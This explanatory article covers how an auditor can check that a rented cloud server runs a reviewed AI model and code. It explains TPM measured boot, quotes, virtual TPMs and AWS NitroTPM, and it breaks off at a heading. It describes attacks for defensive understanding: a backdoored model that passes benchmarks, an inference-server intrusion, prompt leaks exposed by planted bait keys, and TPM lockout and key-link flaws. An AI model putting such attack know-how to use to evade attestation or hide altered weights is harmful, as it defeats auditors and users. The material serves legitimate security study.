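# What must be trusted when an AI system runs on a commercial cloud: hardware attestation and rebuilding from source

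## What has to be trusted when an AI system runs on a rented machine

Cloud computing means renting computers over a network. A company offering an AI model to the public usually rents servers from a cloud provider, which owns and houses the hardware and runs the software that divides it among customers. The servers contain graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic. Renting saves the company from building a data centre, but the company controls only the upper layers of the system its model runs on.

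Four parties have a stake in what the rented machine does. The model owner runs the service. The user sends it prompts, some of them private. The cloud provider supplies the machine. The auditor examines the service on behalf of a regulator, a customer or the public. Some cloud providers also own models, so these roles can overlap. A user's request may also pass through resellers before it reaches the company that runs the model.

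Suppose an auditor has read the source code of an AI service, tested its weights (the numbers the model learned in training), and found both acceptable. The service runs on a rented GPU server in a building the auditor will never enter. The auditor wants evidence that this server runs exactly the reviewed code and weights. The owner might have deployed a cheaper model or last month's version, or an intruder might have added a few lines that copy every prompt elsewhere. The service's answers could look the same in all cases.

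### "Trusted" means able to do harm

The trusted computing base (TCB) of a system is all the hardware, firmware and software whose failure or malice could break the system's security. Firmware is the built-in software that starts and manages a device. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) quotes an older US government definition of the TCB, "the totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system", and defines a trusted process as one with enough privilege to violate the security policy "through incorrect or malicious execution". In this sense, a component is trusted if it is in a position to do damage, even if nobody thinks it deserves trust. Mithril Security's *Trusted Computing Base (TCB)*, which explains a privacy-protecting AI service, makes the same point.

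Shirey uses a separate word, "trustworthy", for a system whose behaviour someone can validate convincingly, for instance by formal analysis or code review. Much of the auditor's work is making trusted parts trustworthy or removing them from the TCB.

What the TCB includes depends on what one is trying to protect. For a user who wants privacy, it includes any network switch that carries unencrypted prompts. An auditor who only wants to know which program the server loads can leave the switch out, because it doesn't affect that.

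### The stack, from the weights to the building

Mithril Security divides the trusted computing base (TCB) of an ordinary cloud-hosted AI service into hardware, hypervisor, guest operating system, and application code with model weights, and notes that this is a simplification. The auditor needs a finer division. Below, "guest" means inside the rented virtual machine, which is a simulated computer, and "host" means the physical server it runs on.

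| Layer | Usual supplier | Harm it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Model owner, or the publisher of an open model | Pass tests, then misbehave on chosen prompts |
| Inference code: loads the weights and answers requests | Open-source projects, with the owner's changes | Copy prompts, alter answers, load other weights |
| Container: the inference code packed with the libraries it needs | Model owner, largely from third-party packages | Run a stranger's code next to the model |
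| Guest operating system | A Linux distributor, often through an image the provider prepared | Read any program's memory and hide what is running |
| Guest firmware: the first code to run in the virtual machine | Cloud provider | Start a different operating system |
| Hypervisor: runs several customers' virtual machines on one server | Cloud provider | Read or change the guest's memory |
| Control plane: the provider's systems for creating, configuring and stopping machines | Cloud provider | Swap a disk, restart from another image, let someone in |
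| Host firmware | Server makers and the cloud provider | Subvert the hypervisor before it starts |
| Processor | A chip maker such as Intel or AMD | Leak data between customers, or sign false evidence |
| GPU | A chip maker, most often Nvidia | Expose weights and prompts, or return altered results |
| Building and staff | Cloud provider or its landlord | Open the case, attach probes, replace parts |

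The owner chooses the top four layers but wrote little of what is in them. SC Media describes an altered model called PoisonGPT that passed benchmarks and answered normally in most contexts but produced misinformation on specific prompts. At the container layer, a self-spreading worm took over the release system of TanStack, a set of JavaScript packages, on May 11, 2026, and published 84 malicious versions in six minutes, according to VentureBeat. These versions carried valid provenance, the record of where and how a package was built, because the project's own pipeline produced them.

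According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), in November 2026 an intruder used a flaw in SGLang, the open-source inference program the company uses to serve models, to run code on one of its servers. The intruder could have watched requests in progress, including requests in a confidential mode that shuts out the machine's operator. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) traces the attack to an SGLang function for updating weights, which can turn incoming data into running code. The function should require an administrator's password, but NEAR AI had never set one, and a second bug, in the company's own proxy, let an outside request reach the function. Volunteer reviewers at teemoon, which makes an app for the service, had been publishing reviews of every NEAR AI software image since July. They noted the missing password in August but missed both steps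 of the attack. An auditor's approval therefore does not take the inference code out of the TCB, because the server may run exactly the code the auditor read, including a flaw the auditor missed.

The provider installs the guest firmware and everything below it, and the owner has to accept what it installs. Bursell's *Security for AI with Confidential Computing* lists what can ordinarily read a customer's program or interfere with it without breaking in: the host operating system, the administrators, the hypervisor and the container runtime (the program that starts containers). The hypervisor, for example, manages the guest's memory and can read it unless special hardware prevents this. The control plane is easy to overlook because it runs on other machines, but someone with an administrator's stolen password may be able to use it to restart the server from a different disk. Some providers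 rent out whole servers with no hypervisor, which removes only that row from the table.

Hardware has flaws too. Mithril Security cites Meltdown and Spectre, two vulnerabilities that affected many modern processors. On physical access, Unmitigated Risk's *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate* cites a rule that Scott Culp of Microsoft published in 2000: if a bad actor has unrestricted physical access to a computer, "it's not your computer anymore". A cloud provider has that access to every server it rents out.

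Lower layers can also feed false information to the layers above them. If the auditor logs in to the rented server and asks for a list of running programs, the operating system supplies the list, and a hostile hypervisor could have tampered with the operating system. Running more checks from inside the machine doesn't solve this.

### Contracts and certificates of compliance

A provider's own report that it is running a program in a protected environment can't establish that it is, because the protection is there in case the provider is dishonest. Bursell illustrates this with a man called Phil, who is asked to run a program this way and says that he has. A contract gives the provider a reason to keep its word and the customer a remedy if it doesn't, provided that the customer finds out. Security certifications such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001 have a similar limit. An assessor looks at an organisation's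 controls and samples its records, which is useful evidence about how the organisation works but very little evidence about what one server has in memory at a given moment. Customers are often badly placed to ask for more. According to a commentary from RUSI, a British security think tank, end-users may lack the contractual leverage and the technical view of their suppliers that they would need to check.

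In November 2026 one such promise got an unusually direct test. Many companies that run AI models for others sell "zero data retention" (ZDR), a promise not to routinely store prompts and responses after processing a request. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reported what happened when the security company Dragos put bait in prompts. According to *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026), the team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November. Each prompt contained unique web links and working keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts, so any use of a link or key showed that a person or automated system had read that particular prompt.

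Attackers were stealing data from three hosting providers, in the earliest case since mid-July, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October and tried some of the keys within hours. In the other two, some of the stolen requests were marked ZDR (zero data retention), according to *anoni.net*'s Chinese-language summary, *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026). Constantin quotes Moore as saying that a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

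Other prompts leaked without a break-in. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* explains that sellers on one resale market, where the lowest bidder takes each request, could switch on logging and keep what customers sent. According to the same summary, the Chinese AI company MiniMax said its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some requests, stored them and automatically visited some of them. Some of those requests had been sold as zero data retention (ZDR). MiniMax switched the system off on the affected routes and found no other disclosure to third parties in the requests it checked.

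OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) confirms the main points. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to many such providers, dropped three of them. It also withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints (each endpoint is one provider's access point for one model), some only as a precaution. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. OpenRouter did not name the three providers, but Miller says they were apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. Phala is a surprising inclusion because it sells only inference on protected hardware, which it offers as proof that it keeps its ZDR policy. However, the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection.

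These figures are a minimum, because someone who copied prompts without using the keys planted as bait would not appear in them. They also concern privacy, whereas the auditor wants to know which software is running. The two questions are related, since a server with its logging switched on is no longer running in the configuration that the customer paid for. The breached providers may have fully intended to follow their policies, but their customers could not tell whether the policies were being followed, and for months neither could the providers.

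### The case for a small TCB

If everything in the TCB can do harm, the TCB should be as small as possible. Unmitigated Risk traces the argument to 1975, when Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out design principles for secure systems, including "economy of mechanism", or keeping the design simple. The US Defense Department's evaluation criteria of the 1980s, known as the Orange Book, made the TCB a formal object of assessment, on the view that a small one is easier to make trustworthy. In 2009 the developers of seL4, an operating-system core kept deliberately small, went as far as proving mathematically that its code does what its specification requires, but nobody has done this for the full stack in the table above.

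The security researcher Dino Dai Zovi has restated the argument for AI, reasoning that if AI makes vulnerabilities 10 to 100 times easier to discover and exploit, "excess attack surface" becomes a liability 10 to 100 times larger. Unmitigated Risk supports this view and argues that organisations could once take up to five years to remove unnecessary code and privileges, but now have perhaps six months.

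The multiplier is an assumption, and defenders can use the same tools, though these help most with code that outsiders can read. An auditor can use an AI system to examine the inference code, but not a hypervisor or control plane whose source only the provider holds. The argument therefore applies most strongly to the layers that the owner and auditor can do least about.

Shrinking the trusted computing base also doesn't solve the auditor's original problem, because someone still has to show that the reviewed program is the one running. An attacker who can replace a small, carefully reviewed program with a lookalike gains as much as before. Classical operating-system security assumed that whoever relied on a boundary also controlled the layer beneath it, but Unmitigated Risk points out that this assumption no longer holds in cloud computing.

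### Hashes, signatures and where checking stops

The evidence for that depends on a few cryptographic tools. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits (32 bytes) for a ten-line script or several hundred gigabytes of weights. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one bit gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. The auditor can therefore compare two hashes instead of two enormous files. A *measurement* is a hash of software or configuration taken before it runs, and the *reference value* is the hash the auditor expects. To compute the reference value for compiled software independently, the auditor needs a reproducible build, in which the same source and tools always produce an identical file.

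A hash alone proves little, because a server running altered code could return the hash of the reviewed code. A digital signature solves part of this problem. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature from the message, and anyone with the public key can check it. Producing a valid signature without the private key is computationally infeasible, so the auditor learns that the holder of a certain key signed this exact message. The message may still be false, or an attacker may control the signing process, as happened at TanStack.

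The auditor also has to know whose key it is, because anyone can generate a pair of keys and attach Intel's name to them. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder. Certificates form a chain, in which the chip maker's root key signs a certificate for an intermediate key, and the intermediate key signs one for the key in an individual chip. The auditor checks each signature up to the root certificate, which the auditor must accept in advance. Shirey calls this acceptance "a matter of policy and choice". In the scheme Bursell describes, the chain leads back to the chip's maker, such as Intel, AMD or Nvidia.

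That establishes who signed the measurement, but whether the measurement is right depends on what took it. If the operating system measured the inference code, the auditor is relying on the operating system, and if the firmware measured the operating system, the auditor is also relying on the firmware. Measured boot is the procedure that records such a sequence as a machine starts. The sequence begins with the *root of trust*, a component the auditor must assume is trustworthy because nothing beneath it can check it.

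In practice, according to a glossary from the US National Academies, a root of trust is a small component that measures software and firmware and typically holds the long-term secrets a system uses to attest to its own state. On a rented server, that component and its secrets are in the provider's building. NIST's *roots of trust*, from the US standards institute, includes the definition "A starting point that is implicitly trusted", while another definition on the same page describes roots of trust as highly reliable components that must be secure by design. An auditor has to trust the component implicitly and hope that it is reliable and secure. AKIT's *root of trust*, an Estonian glossary entry, quotes an international standard that says the component must always behave as expected "because its misbehavior cannot be detected".

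## How a TPM records what a machine has booted and signs the record

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a standardised security component that stores measurements and signs them with a key it does not reveal. Many servers carry one as a small separate chip. It can't read the server's memory or disks or stop a program from running, and all its information about the server's software comes from other software on the same machine. It is useful because after a program has sent it a measurement, neither that program nor any later one can take the measurement back.

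### Measured boot

A server starts in stages. A small piece of firmware runs first and loads the rest of the firmware, which loads the boot loader. The boot loader finds and starts the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the kernel starts everything else. In measured boot, before each stage passes control to the next, it hashes the next stage's code and sends the hash to the TPM. The stages do the same for settings that affect what happens later, such as the kernel's start-up options.

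The order of these steps makes the record hard to falsify. An altered boot loader can send a false hash for the kernel, but it cannot hide its own alteration, because the firmware sent the boot loader's hash to the TPM before running it.

Measured boot records each stage but lets everything run, whereas secure boot checks each stage's signature and blocks any stage without a valid one. Many machines do both. The auditor mostly needs the record, because secure boot accepts any version the vendor has signed, including old ones.

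The TPM keeps the measurements in platform configuration registers (PCRs). A TPM in a PC or server usually has 24 of them, and by convention different parts of the boot go into different registers. Software can't write a value of its choice into the registers used for booting. It can only "extend" them, and the TPM then computes

new PCR = H(old PCR || measurement)

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256 and || means joining two values end to end. When the machine restarts, the boot registers go back to a fixed starting value, normally all zeros.

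Suppose a TPM records three boot stages in one register. The four-digit values below are invented stand-ins for real SHA-256 values, which are 64 hexadecimal digits long. On the right, someone has altered only the boot loader.

| Stage | Measurement, as reviewed | PCR afterwards | Measurement, boot loader altered | PCR afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | none | 0000 | none | 0000 |
| Firmware | 3a7f | 91c2 | 3a7f | 91c2 |
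| Boot loader | c05e | 4d18 | 77b1 | e603 |
| Kernel | 18d4 | b96a | 18d4 | 2f75 |

Each PCR value is the hash of the value above it joined to the new measurement, so 4d18 stands for H(91c2 || c05e). The kernel is identical in both boots, but the final values differ because the altered boot loader changed the value that went into the last hash. Leaving out a stage or swapping two would also change the final value.

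The altered boot loader could try to change the register from e603 to b96a by adding a made-up measurement x for which H(e603 || x) = b96a. A computer would find x almost at once if the values had only four digits, but for 256-bit values the best known method is guessing, which would take around 2^256 attempts. Restarting the machine clears the register, but the original firmware then runs first and measures the altered boot loader again.

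### The endorsement key and the attestation key

The auditor now needs to get these values out of the machine in a form that the machine's own software can't alter. A signature from the TPM would do this if the auditor can tell that the signing key is inside a TPM.

That assurance starts with the endorsement key (EK), which is unique to each TPM. The TPM's maker signs a certificate for the key's public half. *Attestation* (2021), a tutorial from tpm.dev, explains that endorsement keys can generally decrypt but not sign, so the TPM usually can't sign its PCR values with the EK. This restriction is largely for privacy, because the EK stays with the device and anyone who received a signature from it could recognise the device afterwards.

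The TPM signs with an attestation key (AK) instead, which it generates on request. The private half never leaves the TPM in readable form. The TPM also restricts what the key can sign, so that software can't compose a false report of the PCRs and get a genuine signature on it. But an attestation key comes with no certificate from the maker, and anyone could generate a similar key in ordinary software. The auditor links it to the endorsement key as follows:

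1. The server sends the auditor the endorsement certificate and the public halves of both keys.
2. The auditor checks that the certificate leads back to a known TPM maker, then picks a random secret and encrypts it to the endorsement key. The encrypted package also contains the attestation key's "name", a hash of its public half and its properties.
3. The server passes the package to its TPM. The TPM decrypts it, and releases the secret only if a key with that name is loaded in the same TPM.
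4. The server sends the secret back.

A correct answer shows that both keys are in one TPM. The auditor can then issue a certificate for the attestation key and skip the exchange next time. This proof depends on the check in step 3, which researchers found a way to bypass in 2026.

An endorsement certificate identifies a TPM, but not the server it is attached to. In an office or a company's own data centre, staff can record which TPM belongs to which machine during installation, and tpm.dev assumes that such a database exists. An auditor who never enters the building has to get that information from someone else.

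### The quote

A *quote* is a signed statement of what the PCRs contain. The auditor requests one by sending a nonce, a random number used only once, which the TPM includes in the data it signs. Without the nonce, the owner could boot the reviewed software, save the quote, restart with different software and send the saved quote to every auditor who asked.

According to tpm.dev, the signature covers a hash of the selected PCR values, the nonce, the TPM's firmware version and the TPM's clock. It also covers two counters, one that goes up when the machine reboots and one for events such as waking from sleep, and a flag that indicates if the clock might have gone backwards. The reboot counter helps an auditor who checks a server repeatedly. If it has changed since the last quote, the machine has restarted, and what the auditor knew about the earlier boot no longer applies.

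The server sends the quote along with the PCR values and the *event log*, a list of everything the boot stages measured, in order. The auditor first checks the signature and the nonce, and confirms that the hash of the PCR values matches the one in the quote. Then the auditor replays the log, starting from zero and applying the extend rule to each entry. If the result equals the signed PCR values, the log is the sequence of measurements that the TPM received. The log can sit in unprotected memory because altering, deleting or reordering an entry would make the replayed values differ from the signed ones.

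Finally, the auditor compares each log entry with its reference value, ideally one the auditor has computed from source. In the example above, the value 2f75 shows only that something differs from the reviewed boot. The log shows that the firmware and kernel match but the boot loader doesn't. The log also helps the auditor handle harmless differences, such as a firmware setting that varies between servers.

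The software that reads the log must also be correct. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-12681* (2026) describes a flaw in go-attestation, a Google library for checking this kind of evidence. The library misread one type of log entry, so an attacker could craft a log that added hashes of their choosing to the list the verifier trusted. The verifier might then have accepted a compromised boot even if the TPM was working correctly.

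### Sealing a secret to a boot state

A TPM can also use its PCR values locally to control access to a secret. *Sealing* a secret means encrypting it so that only the same TPM can decrypt it, and only under certain conditions. These can include particular PCR values, a PIN or both, as Werling, Prein and colleagues explain in *Hello Again* (2026). BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, uses sealing to unlock the disk automatically when the firmware and boot loader are in a known good state.

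The model owner could seal the key that decrypts the disk holding the weights. If someone restarted the server with an altered boot loader, the PCRs would hold the wrong values, the TPM would not release the key, and the weights would stay encrypted. A stolen disk could not be decrypted in another machine. But legitimate updates also change the PCRs, so an owner who updates the firmware without preparing for the new values can get locked out.

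Sealing is more useful to the owner than to the auditor. The owner chooses the conditions and may well have another copy of the weights, and the TPM can't control what the software does with a key once it has been released. tpm.dev describes a way to give an outside party more control, in which an attestation server holds the disk key and releases it only after checking a fresh quote.

### What a quote proves

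If every check succeeds, the auditor knows only that a TPM that a particular maker vouches for held these PCR values at some moment after the auditor chose the nonce. Concluding that this server is running the code the auditor reviewed takes several more steps, some of which are unreliable.

The first code to run is a root of trust, so the auditor has to assume that it reports hashes correctly. If an attacker has replaced it, it can send the TPM the hash of the original, followed by the correct hashes for every later stage, while loading different code. The TPM would sign the result because it receives only the hashes. Manufacturers therefore try to make the first code hard to change, for example by having the processor check a signature on it before it runs. That helps, but the auditor must then trust the processor to do this check.

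A quote also covers only what the machine loaded, not what happened afterwards. If an attacker breaks into a running program and changes it in memory, no boot stage runs again and no PCR changes. The November attack on NEAR AI's inference server was of this general kind. Asking for quotes more often doesn't reveal such an attack, although it does catch restarts.

Finally, a measurement identifies code but doesn't show whether the code is safe. The version of SGLang with the dangerous weight-update function has a stable hash, and so does a boot loader with a backdoor.

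The measurements described so far usually stop at the kernel and the few files it needs to start. An AI service's inference program and weights are ordinary files that the operating system opens later, so a server can pass every check on its boot record and then load a different model.

### Measuring files while the system runs

Linux has a partial remedy called the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA). With IMA switched on, the kernel hashes a file before a program runs or reads it, adds the hash to a list, and extends a PCR with the hash. This continues as long as the machine is on. The auditor can replay the list against the PCR, just as with the boot log.

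Checking takes more work, however, because programs don't open files in exactly the same order each time. The register therefore has no single expected value, and the auditor has to look up every entry in a list that may have thousands. A policy on the server determines which files the kernel measures. Measuring only executable programs is not enough for a typical AI service, because much of its code is in Python. The kernel treats a Python script as data that the Python interpreter reads, and it treats a file of weights as data too, so the policy has to cover both explicitly.

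The owner can avoid the long list by putting all the programs on a read-only disk image and computing a tree of hashes over it. The hash at the top of the tree depends on every block of the image. That top hash goes into the kernel's start-up options, which measured boot records. The kernel then checks each block it reads against the tree. This gives the auditor one fixed reference value for the whole image, but every change requires building a new image.

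Both methods cover only files, so neither would record code that arrives over the network and runs directly in memory. They also rely on the kernel, so an attacker who takes it over can stop further measurements, though the entries already in the PCR will stay there until the next restart. If the kernel measured the file that carried the attack, the auditor may still find it on the list.

### Discrete, firmware and virtual TPMs

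The TPM standard specifies how a TPM should behave but not how it should be built. A discrete TPM is a separate chip, connected to the processor by wires on the circuit board. It has its own secure storage, but the wires are exposed. Werling and colleagues note that an attacker with access to the board can read sensitive data as it crosses the wires, or reset the chip. The reset is the more serious problem for attestation, which relies on nobody being able to undo a measurement without restarting the machine. If an attacker resets the TPM alone while the server keeps running, the PCRs go back to zero, and software already on the machine can then send it the measurements of a clean boot.

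A firmware TPM is a program that runs in a protected part of the main processor, such as the security coprocessor in an AMD or Intel chip. It has no wires to tap, and it has become the more common type in PCs. But an attacker who compromises the coprocessor can also compromise the TPM, and researchers have broken firmware TPMs this way. A firmware TPM also has no storage of its own, so it keeps its saved data, encrypted, on a flash chip elsewhere on the board.

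A virtual TPM is software that emulates a TPM for a virtual machine. For a rented virtual machine, the cloud provider normally runs this software.

Quotes from all three have the same format, and the auditor checks them the same way. They differ in who vouches for the endorsement key, which may be the maker of the TPM chip, the maker of the processor or, in most clouds, the provider. An auditor who checks the signature but not who issued the certificate misses most of the information in it.

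### The PIN attack of November 2026

In November 2026, Werling and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin showed how to defeat the limit on wrong PIN guesses in firmware TPMs. Windows lets people log in with a PIN as short as four digits. This is reasonable only because the TPM stops accepting guesses after 32 failures and then, by Microsoft's documented default, allows one more every ten minutes. A firmware TPM saves the count of failures with its other data on the flash chip. The researchers couldn't read or edit this data, but they could copy it and later write the old copy back, which returned the count to its earlier value.

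Many newer machines try to prevent this with counters in the flash chip that can only go up. AMD's firmware never checked that a counter had increased, so a small circuit board wired between the processor and the flash chip could block the increase and report success. On an Intel laptop, the researchers briefly disturbed the power supply of a Winbond flash chip, which made it leak the key that authenticates its counter values. Two AMD desktop machines without such counters accepted an old copy with no further tampering.

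The attacker needs to have the machine and open its case. In the researchers' main demonstrations, the attacker also removes the flash chip and wires in the extra board. The attack cuts the worst-case time to find a four-digit Windows PIN from 69 days to 40 hours, and a six-digit BitLocker PIN from 19 years to 20 days. AMD confirmed the flaw in its firmware on November 17 and plans to fix most of the affected chips by February 2027, according to The Hacker News' *New Attack Bypasses TPM Lockout to Crack Windows Hello and BitLocker PINs* (2026).

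This matters a good deal for stolen laptops, but probably not much for the auditor. The attack reveals neither the endorsement key nor the attestation key, and it doesn't let anyone choose PCR values, which start from zero at each boot regardless of what is on the flash chip. Servers in a data centre also generally start without anyone typing a PIN. However, a TPM's reboot counter has to survive a power cut too, so an attacker who can restore old saved data could presumably set that counter back to an earlier value and conceal a restart. The researchers demonstrated the attack only on PINs.

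### The reference-code flaws of August 2026

Intel's researchers found two flaws, made public in August, that directly affect attestation. The flaws come from the reference code that the TPM standards body publishes and manufacturers build on, although TechSpot's *AMD's TPM implementation includes two high-severity flaws* (2026) presented them as a problem with AMD's products. CERT/CC's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026), a notice from a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, lists Intel as affected too.

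*TPM 2.0 Improper Object Slot Reuse* (2026), an advisory from the Trusted Computing Group standards body, describes a flaw that breaks the link between the endorsement key and the attestation key. A TPM can load the public half of an outside key whose private half is stored elsewhere. The attacker loads such a key into a memory slot, removes it, and starts a hash calculation in the same slot. The code doesn't erase the slot in between, so the outside key's name remains there. The attacker then gives the TPM the auditor's encrypted secret. The TPM checks for a key with the right name, finds the leftover name and releases the secret.

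The auditor now believes that the attestation key is locked inside a TPM, but the attacker has the private half in an ordinary file and can use it to sign a quote containing any PCR values and any nonce.

The other flaw also lets an attacker learn the auditor's secret without holding the right attestation key, but more slowly. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 RSA OAEP Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability* (2026), the time the TPM takes to decrypt a message with an RSA key, a common type of key, leaks a little information about the contents. An attacker can work out the secret by sending many altered messages and timing the responses, which takes roughly one decryption per bit. The Trusted Computing Group's *Extended VRT10-11 Guidance* (2026) gives the example of a TPM that needs 100 milliseconds for each 2,048-bit decryption. If the verifier requires an answer within 100 seconds,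 the attacker has time for about 1,000 decryptions and can recover less than half of the padded message.

Both attacks require privileged access to the TPM on the machine itself. TechSpot found this reassuring, and for a home PC it largely is. It is much less reassuring for the auditor, because the model owner administers the rented server and so may already have this access. An owner with this access could use either attack to try to pass off a cheaper model as the reviewed one.

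The number of data centre machines exposed is less clear. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* lists many desktop, laptop and embedded chips, but the only mainstream server processors it lists are the small EPYC 4004 and 4005 series. It omits the larger EPYC ranges, which are more typical of cloud data centres. Servers built on those larger ranges usually have a discrete TPM, and on August 12 CERT/CC still listed the status of three major discrete TPM makers, Infineon, Nuvoton and STMicroelectronics, as "unknown".

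Fixes exist but are slow to reach machines. AMD released most of its fixes to computer makers from May onwards, before the flaws were public, but the makers then have to issue updates for each model. Microsoft had to ship a separate update, described in *KB5123273*, for machines that use its Pluton security processor as their TPM. The Trusted Computing Group therefore advises verifiers to assume that any TPM may still have the slot flaw. It also advises them to check often, because on some machines an attacker can reinstall old TPM firmware after the update.

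The guidance describes another way to link the two keys, which a verifier can use without waiting for the fixes. The verifier sends the TPM a temporary key and has the TPM use it to certify the attestation key. The certificate contains two names for the attestation key, which are identical only if the key is an outside one, so the verifier can detect the trick by comparing them. However, the temporary key is sent encrypted to the endorsement key, and if the endorsement key is an RSA key, an attacker can use the timing flaw to decrypt the temporary key. The auditor should therefore also follow the group's other recommendation and prefer endorsement keys based on elliptic curves, a different kind of cryptography that the timing flaw doesn't affect.

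Virtual TPMs can have the same bugs, since they may be built from the same code. The maintainer of libtpms, an open-source library that many virtual TPMs use, told CERT/CC that an earlier fix had already closed the slot flaw and that normal builds don't have the timing flaw. CERT/CC listed the status of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as "unknown". Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2026) rates the slot flaw as high severity and says customers need to do nothing, because Google will update their systems during planned maintenance. Customers could hardly install the update themselves, because the virtual TPM runs in the part of the machine that Google controls.

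## Attestation rooted in the cloud provider: the virtual TPM

A customer who rents a virtual machine and asks for a TPM usually gets a virtual TPM (vTPM), which is a program rather than a chip. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers one called NitroTPM, which AWS's *NitroTPM for Amazon EC2 instances* describes as "a virtual device". As with a chip, the customer's software can't rewrite the vTPM's PCRs.

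A vTPM's registers and keys are data inside a program that the cloud provider runs, and the provider could alter that program to report any value. Anyone who relies on a vTPM's signature must therefore trust the provider's hypervisor and signing keys.

Relying on the provider is a smaller problem for the auditor than it seems, because the model owner has the most to gain from secretly running a cheaper model and the provider usually has no reason to help. The owner administers everything inside the virtual machine but not the vTPM underneath it, so the provider's signature comes from a third party that is well placed to observe the machine. The signature stops being useful if the provider is dishonest, has been hacked, is under legal orders, or owns the model.

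### What a vTPM removes from the TCB

In a December 2022 post on the blog mjg59, Matthew Garrett, a developer known for work on secure boot in Linux, listed who and what can interfere with a rented virtual machine. Administrators of the host can, and so can anyone who gets a backdoor into the hypervisor. The control plane could add a backdoor to the customer's disk image and start the altered copy. The code in the web page where the customer sets up the machine could silently pick a different image.

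Garrett compares access to a cloud's control plane with access to a company's laptops. Anyone who can push software to the developers' laptops can steal the developers' credentials, so a careful company gives very few people that access. Probably far more people can alter a cloud's control plane, and they have much the same power over every customer of that cloud.

A vTPM takes most of these people out of the TCB. The virtual machine's firmware, which the hypervisor supplies, measures what it boots and records the result in the vTPM. If the control plane provided the wrong image, the measurements won't match the reference values. The auditor therefore no longer has to trust the control plane to choose the right image, but does have to trust the hypervisor.

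The auditor also needs the public key that checks the vTPM's signature. A physical TPM comes with a certificate from its maker. Cloud customers in 2022, other than Amazon's, typically fetched the key through the metadata channel, a service that gives a virtual machine facts about itself, supplied by the control plane. An attacker in full command of the control plane could start an altered image, run an imitation TPM, and hand out the imitation's key. Garrett thought this unfortunate but not fatal, because the part of the control plane that hands out keys is much smaller than the part that sets up machines, and an attacker would need to control both.

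With a virtual TPM, the hypervisor stays in the trusted computing base (TCB). So does the guest firmware, which Garrett expected providers to have modified without publishing the source. Removing the hypervisor from the TCB requires a report signed by the processor, which is how confidential virtual machines work.

Amazon had the weakest arrangement then, but it has since documented its own in detail. Google includes a vTPM in its Shielded VMs, and Microsoft includes one in Azure's Trusted Launch. Both companies also run services that check a machine's boot measurements for the customer. These services help detect accidents and intruders, but they add no independent evidence, because the company that runs the vTPM also runs the check. In 2022 Garrett found a similar practice with reports signed by the processor. Google seemed to pass on only values extracted from them, through its logging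 service, and Azure used its own attestation service.

### Amazon's EC2 instance attestation

EC2 is Amazon's service for renting virtual machines, which it calls instances. An instance starts from an Amazon Machine Image (AMI), a disk image containing an operating system and whatever else the customer has put on it. On September 23, 2025, AWS launched a way to attest to what an instance has booted, including on instances with GPUs and AI chips (AWS, 2025).

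AWS says it added the feature because customers could already set up an instance that even their own administrators could not get into, but nobody could verify that a particular instance was set up that way. An auditor needs this verification because an administrator who can log in after the boot can change the running program without changing any PCR. An image with no way to log in prevents this, provided the auditor can confirm that the server started from it.

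AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* describes a process that starts with building an "attestable" AMI. The build also produces the reference measurements. The owner launches an instance from the image with NitroTPM enabled, and software on the instance requests an attestation document, which serves as the quote. The auditor checks the document's signature and compares its measurements with the reference values.

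AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document* describes the format. An attestation document contains the PCR values, the time, an identifier for the hypervisor module that issued it, and a chain of certificates. It can also contain a nonce, a public key and other data, and the auditor should insist on the nonce. The Nitro Hypervisor signs the whole document, so the auditor doesn't have to link an attestation key to an endorsement key. The slot flaw of August 2026, which broke that link, should therefore not matter here.

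The certificates chain up to a root certificate that Amazon publishes, which is valid for 30 years. An auditor can store it once and never has to ask the control plane for a key, which largely fixes the weakness Garrett described. But the auditor still has to trust Amazon to vouch for its own systems. AWS also tells verifiers to turn off revocation checking, the usual way to learn that an authority has cancelled a certificate. If someone stole a signing key, documents signed with it would pass verification until the key's certificate expired.

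To check that an instance started from an attestable AMI, AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* singles out PCR4, PCR7 and PCR12. PCR0 and PCR1 play no part in that check, because they always hold constant values:

| Register | What it covers | What it tells the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| PCR0 and PCR1 | The first firmware to run, and its data | Nothing, because the values never change |
| PCR4 | The programs that the firmware starts | Which exact image booted |
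| PCR7 | The secure boot policy, including permitted certificates | Who may sign the boot program |
| PCR12 | The command line passed to the boot program | Whether anyone changed the start-up options |

On an ordinary machine, PCR4 covers only an early stage of the boot. In an attestable AMI, the boot program contains hashes of the code it will load later and loads only code that matches. PCR4 can therefore identify all the code on the image, much as the root of a hash tree identifies the contents of a whole disk. The auditor also needs PCR12, because start-up options can change what a boot program does without changing the program itself.

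PCR7 is an alternative for owners who update often. If the owner signs every version with the same certificate and permits no other, PCR7 stays the same across versions. An auditor can therefore learn from it only that the owner approved the software. An image with SGLang's dangerous weight-update function and the repaired image that replaced it could have identical PCR7 values. AWS notes that blocking old images when relying on PCR7 requires creating a new certificate and changing the images and policies to match. An auditor who has reviewed a particular version should ask for PCR4 and PCR12.

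### Why the constant registers matter

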